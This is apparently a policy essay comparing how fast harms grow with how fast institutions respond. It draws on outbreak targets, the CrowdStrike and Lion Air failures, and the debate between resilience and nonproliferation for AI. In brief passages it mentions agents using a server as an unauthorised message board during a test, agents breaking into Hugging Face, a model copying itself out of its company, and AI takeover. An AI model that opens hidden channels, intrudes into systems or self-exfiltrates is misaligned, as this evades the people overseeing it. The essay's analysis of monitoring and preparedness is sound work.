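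According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target in 2021, and the World Health Organization has since included it in its work programme. The target gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one more day to notify the authority responsible for acting, and another seven to complete its early response. The early response consists of seven actions, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public.

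In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (2023), Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The other figures below come from *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) and *7-1-7 data insights*, both by the 7-1-7 Alliance, which helps countries adopt the target.

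| Outbreaks | Detected within 7 days | Notified within 1 day | Early response complete within 7 days | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 emergencies in five countries, 2018–2022 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| 148 outbreaks in 18 countries | 62% | 75% | 47% | 28% |
| Outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases in 12 countries | 73% | 78% | 39% | 23% |

These percentages are only a rough guide, partly because the five countries chose emergencies that represented their main risks and had usable records, rather than sampling at random.

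An outbreak counts as detected once anybody records it, even a clinic that can do little about it. A country can therefore meet the whole target even if someone able to act first hears of the outbreak on the eighth day and the early response takes until the fifteenth. By then, an outbreak that doubles every 15 days has doubled once, but one that doubles every three days has grown 32-fold. Because the target is the same for both, a country can meet it and still respond too late to the faster one.

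Detection is slow mainly because clinics miss cases and patients delay seeking care. In Bochner and colleagues' study, the most common obstacle was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. In Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, about six weeks passed between the first known symptoms and the first confirmed case. *The geography of waiting* reports that 26 of 43 early patients had first gone to private clinics, which had poor links to the national surveillance system. Patients also wait too long before seeking care, a delay that faster laboratories can't shorten. Researchers found this problem in four of the five countries covered by the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

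Responses usually start promptly but take a long time to finish. In 80 per cent of the 41 emergencies, officials completed the first of the seven actions within a day of notification, but the median time to complete all seven was eight days. For vaccine-preventable diseases, the median was 31 days. In the 18-country data, the most common obstacle to a response was lack of resources, which affected 30 per cent of outbreaks.

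In a study of 84 outbreaks in Uganda, described in Resolve to Save Lives' *Association between timeliness of detection, notification and response* (2025), late detection was associated with more cases and deaths, but the time to the initial response made no significant difference. This may be because most responses start within a day or so, which leaves little variation to compare. Severe outbreaks may also get a faster response, which would hide some of its benefit. The time until a measure reaches people varies far more. Vaccination campaigns in poorer countries typically start months after an outbreak begins, and the simulations in *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* suggest that starting within 15 days would reduce cases and deaths by about 80 per cent in cholera outbreaks and about 35 per cent in meningitis outbreaks.

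### Deciding in advance

In December 2024, a patient with cholera symptoms arrived at a health centre in South Sudan while the disease was surging there. The health ministry had a team and flexible funds ready, and it ended the outbreak after six confirmed cases and no reported deaths, according to Global Health NOW's *7-1-7 Target Proven to Prevent Outbreaks Before They Spread* (2026). Ready money removes the most common obstacle to a response, though we can't tell from one success how often this works. Bochner and colleagues also cite a Nigerian study in which a standing fund for outbreak investigations led to faster responses.

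Officials can also decide in advance which signal will trigger a response, what the response will be, and who may order it without asking anyone else. They can even automate the order, as American stock exchanges do by halting trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7 per cent. This removes decision time from the total lag, though the response still takes time to work. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether to stop a test because agents were using a server as a message board. If the company had decided beforehand that any unauthorised channel between agents would stop a test, the staff would only have had to recognise that the message board was such a channel.

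In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a public registry of such decisions for AI. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that has copied itself out of its company but can't improve itself. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

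AI companies already have some triggers of this kind, but Mengesha points out that these are mostly internal and cover one hazard at a time. Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another company passed a danger threshold without them. A bond would make backing out more expensive, but a company could still avoid acting by arguing that the trigger hadn't been met, so somebody else would need to be able to check whether it had.

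Plans work best for familiar emergencies. According to *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*, Uganda went from detection to diagnosis at about three times the rate for common types of outbreak as for rare ones. This may be partly because rare diseases are harder to diagnose, which practice can't change. But practice probably helps with the rest of the response, such as knowing whom to call, and people can practise that before a new kind of AI incident happens.

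### How much evidence is enough?

Early alarms usually rest on weaker evidence, so people who respond sooner will respond to more false alarms. Acting is better than never acting if:

probability that the harm is real × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting

Suppose a health officer sees a cluster of fevers that has a 30 per cent chance of being a dangerous outbreak. A response costs $12 million. A real outbreak would do $200 million of damage if nobody responded, but only $20 million if she responded today. Responding today therefore avoids $54 million of damage on average (30 per cent of $180 million), which is well worth the $12 million.

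But she could also wait three days for a laboratory test. A real outbreak would double in that time, raising the damage it did before she stopped it from $20 million to $40 million.

| Choice | Calculation ($ million) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act today | 12 + 0.3 × 20 | $18 million |
| Wait for a perfect test | 0.3 × (12 + 40) | $15.6 million |
| Wait for a test that misses one real outbreak in ten | 0.3 × (0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 200) | $20 million |
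| Never act | 0.3 × 200 | $60 million |

She should wait if the test is perfect, even though the harm may double, because there is a 70 per cent chance that the test will save her from a needless response. If the test misses one real outbreak in ten, she should act today. The first formula can't settle this, because it compares acting with doing nothing. With a perfect test on the way, acting at once is better only if:

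p × extra damage from waiting > (1 − p) × cost of acting

Here p is the probability that the harm is real. In the example, the two sides are equal when p is 37.5 per cent, which is the threshold for acting. But if the test is late and will take another three days, waiting for it would add $40 million of damage to a real outbreak, and the threshold falls to 23 per cent. The officer's estimate of 30 per cent is now high enough for her to act, although she has no new evidence about whether the outbreak is real.

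Less evidence is enough to justify a cheaper response. If isolating the patients cost only $1 million and was just as effective, she should do it at once for any chance of a real outbreak above about 5 per cent.

When a harm is very rare, most alarms will be false, but responding to them may still be right. Suppose that one run in 10,000 of an AI agent is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 99 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Only about one flagged run in 100 is dangerous. If checking a run costs $100 and a dangerous run would do $1 million of damage, each check still prevents almost $10,000 of damage on average. But the person checking will find nothing about 99 times out of 100 and may stop looking carefully. Mengesha warns that false alarms also create pressure to relax the standards, an effect that is easy to overlook when considering one alarm at a time.

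New laws make acting even riskier because they are hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early on AI may entrench measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### When the response does the damage

Automatic responses act on a false alarm as fast as on a real one. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX made the flight software behave as though the plane were about to stall. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The software relied on only one of the plane's two sensors of this kind.

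Several automatic responses can also combine to cause a disaster. In August 2003, protective switches in the North American power grid disconnected heavily loaded lines as if they were faulty. The electricity shifted to other lines, switches disconnected those too, and about 50 million people lost power.

An attacker can set off a defence on purpose. If a company locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the employees' usernames can lock them all out.

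Designers can reduce these dangers by requiring two independent signals and by limiting automatic responses to small steps that a person can easily reverse. They can also set a cap, such as letting software disconnect at most 20 laptops without approval. A false alarm then can't disconnect the whole office. But a fast worm would soon infect more than 20 machines, and disconnecting the rest would have to wait for approval, which brings back some of the delay that automation was meant to remove.

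### Slowing the harm and moving the limit

The other two ways of gaining time don't depend on anyone noticing the harm early.

| Measure | How it gains time | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Fewer people have a product when its faults appear | Later users wait for the benefits |
| Rate limits | The harm takes longer to double | Heavy but legitimate users have to slow down |
| Separated networks | An intruder has more barriers to cross and can reach less | Staff find it harder to share data |
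| Reserves | More damage is needed before a system fails | Money and space that people could use for something else |
| Backups | Owners can restore what an attacker destroys | Storage, and time to test the copies |

Staged release, rate limits and separated networks slow useful activity as well as harm. Reserves and backups mostly cost money.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its security software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

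Staged release works less well for rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, a first group of 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of encountering it. Bengio and colleagues note that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so any stages have to come before publication.

Rate limits can greatly slow the spread of a harm, but only if they apply to nearly everyone. In the worm simulations by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, a worm that tried 1,000 addresses a second doubled about every eight seconds. If every machine could contact only one new address a second, the worm would take more than two hours to double. If half the machines had no limit, it would double about every 16 seconds, because the unlimited machines would do almost all the spreading. Someone reading web pages would hardly notice the limit, but it would slow a busy mail server.

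Separation limits how far a harm can spread. If a company divides its network into ten equal parts with no connections between them, a worm that enters one part can infect at most a tenth of the machines. In practice, staff want connections between the parts. Worms like NotPetya also steal passwords, so an administrator's password that works in every part can undo the separation.

Doubling a reserve doubles the time available against a steady harm, but against an exponentially growing one it adds only the time the harm takes to double. A reserve can also fail because of something outside it. Bengio and colleagues report that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline employees couldn't get to work.

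Backups delay the point of no return only if some of them are older than the damage. If an intruder has been altering a company's records for 60 days and the company keeps 30 days of backups, every backup contains altered records. The company can avoid this by keeping backups longer or detecting intruders sooner.

### What exists for AI

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but software for recognising AI-made content is at an early stage. For most measures, there is little concrete evidence that they work against harms from AI.

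Funding is also small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society, whereas private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. Mengesha thinks underinvestment is predictable, because a company that slows its development or pays for standby staff bears the whole cost of a benefit that everyone shares.

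In July 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). They gave societal resilience its own chapter for the first time because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They want developers and governments to share incident reports, as competing aircraft makers share accident data, and to give AI agents identity credentials so that others can trace the agents' actions. Credentials are more developed than tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, which mostly work only inside individual systems.

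Agent credentials might have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had broken in. But an agent that steals passwords may not show its own credentials, and the Singapore Consensus acknowledges that determined adversaries can evade most such monitoring. It also says existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better tools will achieve little unless companies have stronger reasons to use them.

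Governments could also measure how well prepared they are. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services. Coping capacity covers what the country can use in an emergency, including medical stockpiles, security specialists and how widely people install software patches. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training more specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

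A trial assessment of Australia found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and in the government's own cybersecurity. It couldn't determine whether the country was resilient enough overall, because it had no standard for comparison. For biological threats, it relied partly on the Global Health Security Index, which Bochner and colleagues criticise for measuring what a country has rather than how its systems perform in a real emergency. A vaccine stockpile gets the same score in such an index whether officials can distribute it in two days or two months.

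Recording the dates of AI incidents, as health ministries do for outbreaks, would fill part of this gap. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal took 54 days to detect and 29 days to report, while the 7-1-7 standard allows seven days and one day. The agency then took five and a half days to read the email and take the portal offline, within the seven days allowed. Seven days would be far too long for an AI that copied itself every few hours, so targets for AI would have to depend on how fast each kind of harm can grow. Even a simple record of dates can reveal weaknesses that a count of cybersecurity specialists would not, such as an inbox for security warnings that staff check only once a day.

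## Does the test favour resilience or nonproliferation for AI?

Governments can prepare society to cope with harm from AI, or they can limit who gets powerful AI in the first place. Their choice depends partly on how much time a response would have. A common argument for resilience is that there will be plenty:

1. AI spreads slowly through society.
2. Its harms will therefore grow slowly.
3. People will therefore notice them in time.
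4. Institutions will then be able to respond.

The argument works only for harms where all four statements are true. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the first at length, but they don't claim the others follow from it.

### Does slow adoption mean slow harm?

For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners had to redesign whole buildings before they gained much from it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes.

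Besides the doctors who use ChatGPT, the AI Futures Project cites lawyers and officials as evidence that people adopt AI without waiting for their employers. In one study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year, and in a survey, 51 per cent of government employees used it at least several times a week. Some of them may only use it to tidy up emails, so the figures don't show that courts or ministries depend on AI. But a regulator who watches only official projects will probably miss much of the use. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulators could act too late if adoption is very rapid, though in 2025 they knew of no example in tasks where mistakes are serious.

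AI's harms may spread quickly even if AI itself spreads slowly. The North American power grid took most of a century to build, yet the blackout of August 2003 spread across much of it within minutes. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Brian Jackson (2026) expects AI to cause accidents of this kind. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because people have little time to detect and correct errors. Companies now want to put AI agents into many such systems.

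Slow adoption therefore limits how far a failure can spread, but it may still reach that limit quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for wide adoption.

### Do people notice slow harms and act on them?

The response to ozone depletion is an encouraging example. Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 and later in spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and the agreement came into force in 1989, less than fifteen years after the first warning.

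The ozone case only partly supports waiting until a harm appears. Molina and Rowland predicted ozone loss from chemistry eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and the United States had banned most CFC spray cans by 1978. The remedy was closer to nonproliferation than to resilience, because governments restricted a product at its source. They could do this because fairly few companies made CFCs and those companies could develop substitutes. Even so, scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

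Asbestos is a discouraging example. A British factory inspector warned about the dust in 1898, but Britain didn't limit it in any factories until 1931 and didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears at least 30 years after exposure and still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

Suppose that the use of such a material doubles every ten years, and that it kills people 30 years after they breathe it in. In the year when doctors count the first 100 deaths, people are already breathing in enough to cause 800 deaths a year. A ban then would save nobody for 30 years. The harm grows slowly, but most of the damage that doctors will eventually see is already unavoidable.

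Some AI harms could have a similar delay, like the loss of skills in a country that hands its tax collection to AI. Noticing the harm wouldn't be enough either, since people went on using asbestos for most of a century after British officials learned it was dangerous.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because they think governments couldn't enforce nonproliferation. Many organisations publish how they build their models, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore a licence. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no physical bottleneck as hard to get around as the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. To keep an ability scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to capable closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers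 between countries.

They also recall that the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. It controlled exports and investigated a programmer for releasing such software. Court rulings and later governments undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

American rules would also miss many capable models. Simon Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American ban could stop American companies from using them, but a criminal elsewhere could still download them.

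Chinese developers may set limits of their own. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that allows it to withhold the weights of its most capable future models if it can't show a margin of safety against severe risks. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), the company will test models without the protections of its online service, since downloaded copies don't include them. The policy is a promising sign that limits are possible without a treaty, but it is voluntary, and DeepSeek hasn't yet withheld a model under it.

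Narayanan and Kapoor's other main objection is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. One stolen file or one cheaper way of training could undo it, and a country that had relied on it might have no other defences ready. Limits on access can also slow the response to an attack. Hugging Face analysed its break-in with an open-weight model because the commercial ones blocked its requests.

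Resilience has neither problem. A hospital with good backups can recover from ransomware whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open one or no AI at all. If one hospital neglects its backups, the others still have theirs.

But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and many schools, hospitals and small businesses to improve their defences. A president can restrict a few AI companies by order, which makes nonproliferation tempting. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking instead. The poor record weakens their case more than they acknowledge, because existing governments have to respond in time. Those governments might enforce nonproliferation badly too, but they could still impose a weak restriction on five companies sooner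 than they could get 5,000 hospitals to adopt good security.

### The case for limiting access first

People who want to limit access first think that some harms will spread too fast for any response to catch up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have made an unusually clear case for limiting access, which the AI policy researcher Helen Toner summarises and then criticises in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The three want governments to track advanced chips and developers to guard their models' weights and build in safeguards against misuse. They argue that advanced AI could help terrorists release a new biological weapon, that some terrorists would certainly try, and that a single success could kill millions.

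The arithmetic of an epidemic supports them. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the growth, one infection would become eight billion in about 100 days. Britain gave its first COVID-19 vaccinations eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was extraordinarily fast for a new vaccine. Lockdowns and masks could slow the virus in the meantime, but they would badly disrupt people's lives and the economy, so preventing the release would be much better than responding to it.

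Attackers can also adapt faster than their victims. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. This is a good reason to worry about hospitals but a weaker argument for nonproliferation, because ransomware gangs were outpacing hospitals before they had AI.

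The strongest argument for limits is that a company can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back. Waiting is therefore valuable, as in the wetland example, provided people use the time to learn something or prepare.

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that the government would use each new technology as a reason to extend its power over what people may publish, and would rarely give that power up. The history of encryption suggests that courts and voters can sometimes force it to, though in that case it took years.

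### Adaptation buffers

Toner accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but she thinks trying to prevent access indefinitely is the wrong goal. She distinguishes between limiting access to the most advanced AI of the day, which always takes enormous computing power, and limiting access to a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. The cost of achieving a fixed ability falls quickly once somebody has done it.

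Suppose that the first model with this ability costs $100 million to train, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would be about $1.2 million after four years and about $15,000 after eight. A government that at first had to watch a few large companies would then have to watch anyone who could afford $15,000.

Export controls on chips can therefore work for one purpose and fail for another. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

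Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help power companies improve their security, for example, or build up the capacity to make vaccines quickly. The buffer begins when experts can clearly see an ability coming, which may be before any model has it:

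buffer = warning before the first model + time until the ability is widely available

If experts foresee an ability eight months ahead, and open models match it four months after the first model has it, defenders have a year to prepare. Toner would lengthen both periods, the first with better forecasts and the second with limited delays in releasing open models. She thinks some people who call for nonproliferation want only such a delay, and that they would be more convincing if they said so.

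Her argument is sound within the limits she acknowledges. She is pessimistic about our chances if AI improves so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years. She also confines the argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

### Is four months enough?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an October estimate of six to seven months for cyberattacks.

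In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute also measured the lag on cyberattacks. It found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short, narrow tasks as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The institute warns that open models may not catch up with the latest closed models as quickly, because two of them made unusually large advances in April 2026.

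The table compares the four months with the time that some real defences took.

| Defence | Time it took | Within four months? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical full repair of a critical software flaw (2026 report) | 43 days | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from published genome to first use in Britain | 11 months | No |
| Windows firewall on by default, counting from the Slammer worm | About 19 months | No |
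| Encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers | Nearly 8 years | No |

Four months is enough to repair known flaws, but too short for most defences that people have yet to design. The 43 days also start only when an organisation can begin the repair. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after developers had published the fixes in their code but before users received the update. For such flaws, the useful response is to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. A few more months of restricted access would help only if developers used them to shorten that delay.

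A modest delay can still be valuable. Suppose that a new defence takes twelve months to build and the buffer is four months. Attackers then have the ability for eight months before anyone has the defence. If developers hold back open models for another six months, this dangerous period shrinks to two months. But if the defence takes ten years, the same delay shortens the dangerous period by only about 5 per cent. If nobody builds the defence, the delay only postpones the danger.

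The four-month lag arose while developers were largely free to publish their models, so a strict international agreement might lengthen it considerably. We therefore can't determine from the lag alone how much time nonproliferation could add, but it does show how much such an agreement would have to change. The lag is also an average over many abilities, and one leaked model could eliminate it.

### What if nobody knows the times?

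People rarely know the relevant times until afterwards, but rough estimates are often enough for the comparison. A response that takes between two weeks and three months will come in time for a harm that needs at least a year to become irreversible, and far too late for one that needs at most an hour. The uncertainty matters only when the two ranges overlap. They don't overlap for a fast computer worm and a human committee, but they overlap almost completely for an AI takeover, because forecasts of its speed run from months to decades and nobody has tested a response.

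Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities don't help in such cases, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models to calculate with. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project answers that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were sure they were safe. Its example is a 3 March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, which described two camps. One projected the growth of COVID-19 forward and expected a pandemic. The other believed that the world seldom changes quickly and thought the worst outcomes unlikely, even if it couldn't explain why.

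The growth camp was right, but it could count cases doubling, and people worried about AI takeover have no comparable measure. The example is still a fair warning against demanding proof, because much of the damage was unavoidable by the time the case counts would have convinced everybody.

The two sides could agree on many resilience measures, which help whether AI advances quickly or slowly. They disagree about measures such as encouraging open-weight models, which spread power and give defenders better tools but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and staying ready to change course.

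Changing policy is itself an adaptive response, so it has to be fast enough to catch up with the harm. A government can cancel a subsidy within months, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If a new law takes two years to pass, being ready to pass it offers little protection against a danger that develops in one year. Staying ready therefore means deciding beforehand which evidence would change the policy, and being much more careful with steps that nobody can undo.

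A sensible policy under this uncertainty would begin with defences that help however fast the harm grows. Developers could withhold the weights of models with new and dangerous abilities for a limited time while giving defenders early access. Each delay should have an end date and a list of defences to finish by then. Otherwise the government could keep extending the restriction without making anyone safer, or lift it before the defences were ready.

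### Which harms call for which strategy?

The comparison favours different strategies for different harms. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and those on seizing power and takeover are the least certain.

| Harm | How the times compare | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with AI-written messages | Victims often notice within weeks, and banks can block or refund some payments | Resilience |
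| Attacks on newly found software flaws | Attackers may need hours, while typical repairs take 43 days | Early access for defenders, a short delay for others and faster repairs |
| A fast computer worm | It doubles in seconds, so people can't respond in time | Automatic defences, with a delay if it gives people time to install them |
| An engineered pandemic | Cases may double in days, while a vaccine takes months | Limits on dangerous abilities and materials, as well as preparation |
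| Gradual loss of skills and influence | It takes years but is easy to overlook | Monitoring, and keeping people able to do the work |
| A company or government seizing power with AI | It might take months, with few clear signs | Outside oversight and less concentrated access |
| Takeover by a superintelligence | Nobody knows, and there may be no second try | Limits on building one until developers can show it is safe |

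Limiting who can download a model does nothing to prevent a takeover that begins inside the company that built it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a similar point in *Our position on open-weights models*. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, which it could do without publishing anything. He therefore rejects a ban on open-weight models, even though they compete with his company's products.

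The dangers in the last two rows of the table also call for opposite policies. If a government allows only two companies to build the most powerful AI, inspectors have fewer places to watch for a dangerous system, but each company becomes a bigger threat if its leaders want power for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor call this tension inescapable. Inspectors who answer to someone other than the companies and the president could reduce it, but the government would have to appoint them before either danger became visible.
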